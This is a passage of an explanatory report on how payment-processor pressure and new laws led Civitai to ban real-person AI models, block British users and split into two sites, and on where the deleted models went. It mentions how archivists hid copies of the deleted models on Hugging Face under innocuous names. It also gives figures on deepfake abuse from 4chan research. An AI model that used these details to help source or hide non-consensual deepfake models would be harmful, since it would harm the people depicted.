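The attempt failed, and Civitai's *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) gave users three days' notice that they would no longer be able to buy memberships or Buzz, the site's currency, by card. Civitai urged users to buy a year's membership or a large supply of Buzz while they could. It promised cryptocurrency payments within days and direct bank transfers for Americans soon after, and expected to take cards again the following month. The processor then left a day early without warning. Card payments took almost five months to return, and then worked only on the new safe-for-work site.

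Users asked why Civitai kept the April rules, which had failed to save card payments. Civitai replied that specialist processors would not begin talks without the rules. As in the online communities that Frey and Schneider describe, users could complain but had no say in the decision. Civitai had little control either, and the processors had no reason to consider users' complaints.

On 23 May, Civitai announced that it was removing all models and images of real people. According to *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, an article for 404 Media (Maiberg, 2025), the company called the ban "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and also cited stricter regulation in several countries, naming the US Take It Down Act and the EU AI Act. The payment partners set the deadline and wanted the removal finished that week, although Wagner and Cetinic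 read the announcement mainly as a claim of legal compliance.

Before the ban, Civitai relied on people to find models of themselves and request their removal. Under the ban, they no longer had to ask, but moderators had to recognise the person depicted. Maiberg doubted that automated systems could recognise people who were not well known. These people are also the least likely to find out that a model of them exists.

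Civitai and 404 Media disagreed about why the processors had left. Civitai said that some payment companies considered any generative AI site with mature content high risk, even if the content was legal, and that its users had done nothing to cause the cutoff. 404 Media said the processors did not want to be associated with models that people used to make non-consensual pornography. Later events give Civitai's explanation some support, because banning real-person models did not bring card payments back, while a site with no explicit content could take them. But specialist processors also insisted on the ban, so they evidently cared about real-person models too.

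### What the new laws required

President Trump signed the Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025, four days before Civitai's ban. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate pictures of an identifiable person without their consent, including pictures made with AI. Websites that host users' content must also let people report such pictures, and must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Sites had until May 2026 to set up this process, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces the requirement.

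The Act covers intimate pictures, whereas Civitai mostly deleted models. People can use an adapter trained on an actress's face to make an intimate picture, but the adapter itself is not one. Civitai's rules already prohibited explicit pictures of real people, so the Act mainly added a deadline and a penalty. The EU AI Act, as it stood in 2025, required people who publish deepfakes to label them but did not generally ban models of real people. Civitai's ban on such models therefore went well beyond both laws.

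Britain's Online Safety Act had a more direct effect. It covers foreign sites with enough British users, whatever the size of the company. Ofcom, the regulator, told every platform that hosts pornography to introduce "highly effective" age checks by 25 July 2025 (Antoniou, *Implementation of age verification requirements under the Online Safety Act 2023*, 2025). Further duties to protect children from harmful content took effect the same day (Kingsley Napley, *New Child Safety Duties Under the Online Safety Act*, 2025).

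Civitai blocked British visitors one minute before that day began. *Civitai Blocking Access to the United Kingdom*, a post by Shakes Fist on the discussion site Slashdot, reproduces the company's reasons. Civitai said it would have to write two legal risk assessments, keep records of its compliance, check users' ages and moderate more kinds of content. The law was more than 250 pages long, and Ofcom's guidance was more than 3,000. Fines could reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater, and managers could face criminal charges. Civitai had already met Home Office officials several times to defend AI-generated content, so it did not expect Ofcom to overlook it.

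Civitai blocked access from Britain because it decided that it could not afford to comply with the Act. It estimated that compliance would require hundreds of hours of work, tens of thousands of dollars in legal fees and a larger moderation team. Losing card payments two months earlier probably made the decision easier. A petition against the block gained more than 17,000 signatures, which obliged the government to reply, but the government did not change the law.

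In September 2026, Ofcom began a new enforcement programme for adult and messaging services and contacted 25 services it considered high risk. According to Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, several agreed to use a system that recognises copies of intimate pictures reported by victims, while several others blocked British users.

Legal and commercial pressure are hard to separate completely, because a new law can make payment companies more cautious about whose money they handle. A licence could have a similar effect to legal or commercial pressure. Less than a week after the British block, Civitai had to restrict explicit pictures made with Stability AI's newer models because Stability AI had changed its use policy.

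### One catalogue on two sites

The number of people buying Buzz fell 53%, from 29,500 in April 2025 to 13,800 in September. Civitai Green started in August as a filtered view of the main site. In October, Civitai made it a separate safe-for-work site with its own currency, which people could buy by card through the payment processor Stripe.

The company also began letting users of the main site spend Blue Buzz, the free currency they earned by taking part, only on safe-for-work pictures. They now needed Yellow Buzz to generate explicit pictures, which they could buy, receive as tips or earn from others who paid to use their models. Civitai said the processors had required this, and that the change would also stop people from using free credit to test how much harmful content they could get past its filters. It admitted that the change "sucks for some creators".

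Users could still train LoRAs with Blue Buzz, because Civitai classed training as safe-for-work "infrastructure". The rule therefore restricted explicit pictures more than the tools for making them. Civitai had made a similar distinction in its earlier rules on celebrities.

In the same announcement, Civitai described its main site as "freedom-first" and said this would not change. About six months later, it moved explicit material to civitai.red and made civitai.com safe for work. Sogni's *The creator-first Civitai alternative*, a page by a competitor with an interest in making the move sound inconvenient, dates the split to April 2026 and says the new site accepted only cryptocurrency. Other programmers did have to adapt to the move. LykosAI's *StabilityMatrix v2.15.8*, an update to a program for managing image models, sends links to explicit content to what it calls the "mature-content"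 domain. Payment pressure is the most likely reason for the split, since it had led Civitai to open the safe-for-work site in 2025.

The two sites still shared much of their catalogue. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026) collects the company's own updates from August to November 2026. One update let people give a model a different title, description and cover picture on each site. The files, reviews and download counts stayed the same, so the split changed what visitors saw more than which files existed. Civitai checked only the civitai.com version of the listing for mature content.

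According to Civitai's instructions for programmers, requests from restricted regions or through its safe-for-work domain may return fewer results without any message explaining why, so visitors and programmers could easily miss the difference. Paying with cryptocurrency also created problems that card users did not have. Until a correction in September 2026, the payment screen sometimes failed to show the minimum payment, and users could not recover payments below it.

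Civitai never fully accepted the ultimatum. It kept explicit pictures of fictional people but moved them to another web address, where users could no longer pay in the usual way. The company also announced plans for software that would let anyone run an independent version of Civitai with its own rules, so that no payment company or government could close every version. If the plan succeeds, a ban like the one on real-person models would be much harder to repeat.

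### Where users took the deleted models

Users began saving models before Civitai announced its ban on depicting real people. A Discord group formed earlier in May, after Civitai made clear that payment companies were demanding changes. The group had more than 100 members when the ban came and several hundred later. In a Telegram channel for non-consensual AI pornography, people urged each other to download as many models of real people as they could.

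The archivists had less time than they expected. Maiberg found that many models were inaccessible within days of the announcement, and one archivist said there were "many thousands such models which cannot be backed up". Civitai had promised uploaders a short period to retrieve their work, which is fair to someone who spent weeks on a harmless model of an actor. But the weeks of public negotiation before the ban had also warned everyone who wanted the models for abuse.

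Some people looked to other model-sharing sites. Tensor.Art offered much the same features as Civitai, but in July 2025 it "temporarily" restricted models and posts involving pornography or celebrities, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Tensor.Art also blamed payment processors. Users could switch sites, but both sites relied on payment companies.

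Hugging Face was probably less exposed to this pressure, because it serves AI developers in general and does not depend on people paying to make explicit pictures. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that the archivists uploaded the deleted models there in batches, under names such as "Test model", so a search for a celebrity would not find them. 404 Media identified more than 5,000 of them using Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models. Before the ban, Hawkins and colleagues had found fewer than 200 models of real people there, although they had left out the least used ones.

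Hugging Face did not respond to several requests for comment or to questions about how it would moderate the models. Its rules prohibited sexual content "created without explicit consent" but did not specifically forbid models of real people. Two of the 5,000 models reproduced Vladimir Putin and might be wanted for satire, but the vast majority reproduced female celebrities. The company's ethics group says that AI should respect the consent of the people it affects, but the content rules did not require this of people uploading models.

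### What people on 4chan were still using

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) examines a 4chan board where people ask others to make sexual pictures of women and men they name or show in a photograph. Over 41 days from late January 2026, the researchers identified 24,105 such images and videos. They also collected 4,216 working links to models from the discussions and from guides people shared there.

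Their publishers had described 1,451 of these models as NSFW. Of those, 864 were LoRAs that reproduced a particular person, and 98.6% of these LoRAs depicted female celebrities. One public archive supplied 98.7% of the NSFW models. Almost all the models on the archive had first appeared on Civitai or Hugging Face, and the original site had deleted 63% of them at least once.

The figures show that a late ban cannot withdraw models that people have already copied. Cui and colleagues conclude that sites should focus on stopping harmful models before anyone can download them. The figures do not show that most deleted models survive, because the researchers counted only links that still worked, which excluded any model that had disappeared completely.

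404 Media's count is more useful for this purpose because it can be compared with the number of models Civitai deleted. Civitai removed at least 50,000 models of real people, and 404 Media found about a tenth as many on Hugging Face. More copies undoubtedly existed on other sites and home computers, but someone who wanted a model of a particular minor celebrity could no longer count on finding one with a simple search.

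The 63% figure also suggests that more than a third of the archive's models were never deleted from the original sites, though Hugging Face and Civitai may have made them harder to find. Because the archive accounts for a large share of this community's supply, action against that one site could interrupt much of it, at least until somebody copied the files again.

Bans on real-person models may matter less because newer programs can undress or animate a person from a single photograph without a special model. A LoRA of someone requires a set of photographs, which is easier to assemble for an actress than for a classmate. Cui and colleagues attributed 36.4% of the fully generated images of celebrities to SDXL, the base model for many celebrity LoRAs, but only 18.2% of such images of other people. They attributed about two-thirds of the videos to Wan, whose share differed much less between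 celebrities and other people.

About 56% of the images and videos showed people whom the researchers did not classify as celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. Part of this difference arises because an important earlier study examined a marketplace that allowed only celebrities. The researchers' classifier was also wrong about 12% of the time in a test on 100 images, and could easily have misclassified a minor influencer as a private person. But even if the true share were much lower, many victims would be people whom a ban on celebrity models does little to protect.

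### Evidence that the bans reduced access and use

The best evidence that the ban made abuse harder comes from people who were committing it. A prolific maker of non-consensual pornography wrote in the Telegram channel that Maiberg followed, "The removal of those models really affect me." This person had no obvious reason to exaggerate the ban's success to others who shared the same interest. Maiberg still expected the effect to be temporary, because the models' makers could upload them elsewhere.

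Evidence about ordinary use is weaker. One model maker reported in *Peaks, Policies, and Patterns* that daily use of their models on Civitai's generator peaked on 24 April 2025 and was about 20% lower by early June. Any comparison with the peak day is bound to show a fall. The same person's follow-up, *Beyond the Peak* (2025), makes a fairer comparison and finds 12% fewer generations in the first four days of July than the average for the same days of the previous four months. Some of those months came after the bans, so the comparison may understate the fall.

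The larger drop in Buzz buyers could have happened without any new content rules. Someone who had always paid by card and did not own cryptocurrency might have stopped buying. British customers also lost access in July. None of these figures include pictures that people made at home, where they could still use every model they had saved.

No one appears to have measured how Civitai's ban affected the number of sexual deepfakes. The closest comparison is Reddit's 2018 closure of r/deepfakes, which seems to have driven away many casual users but not the most committed ones.
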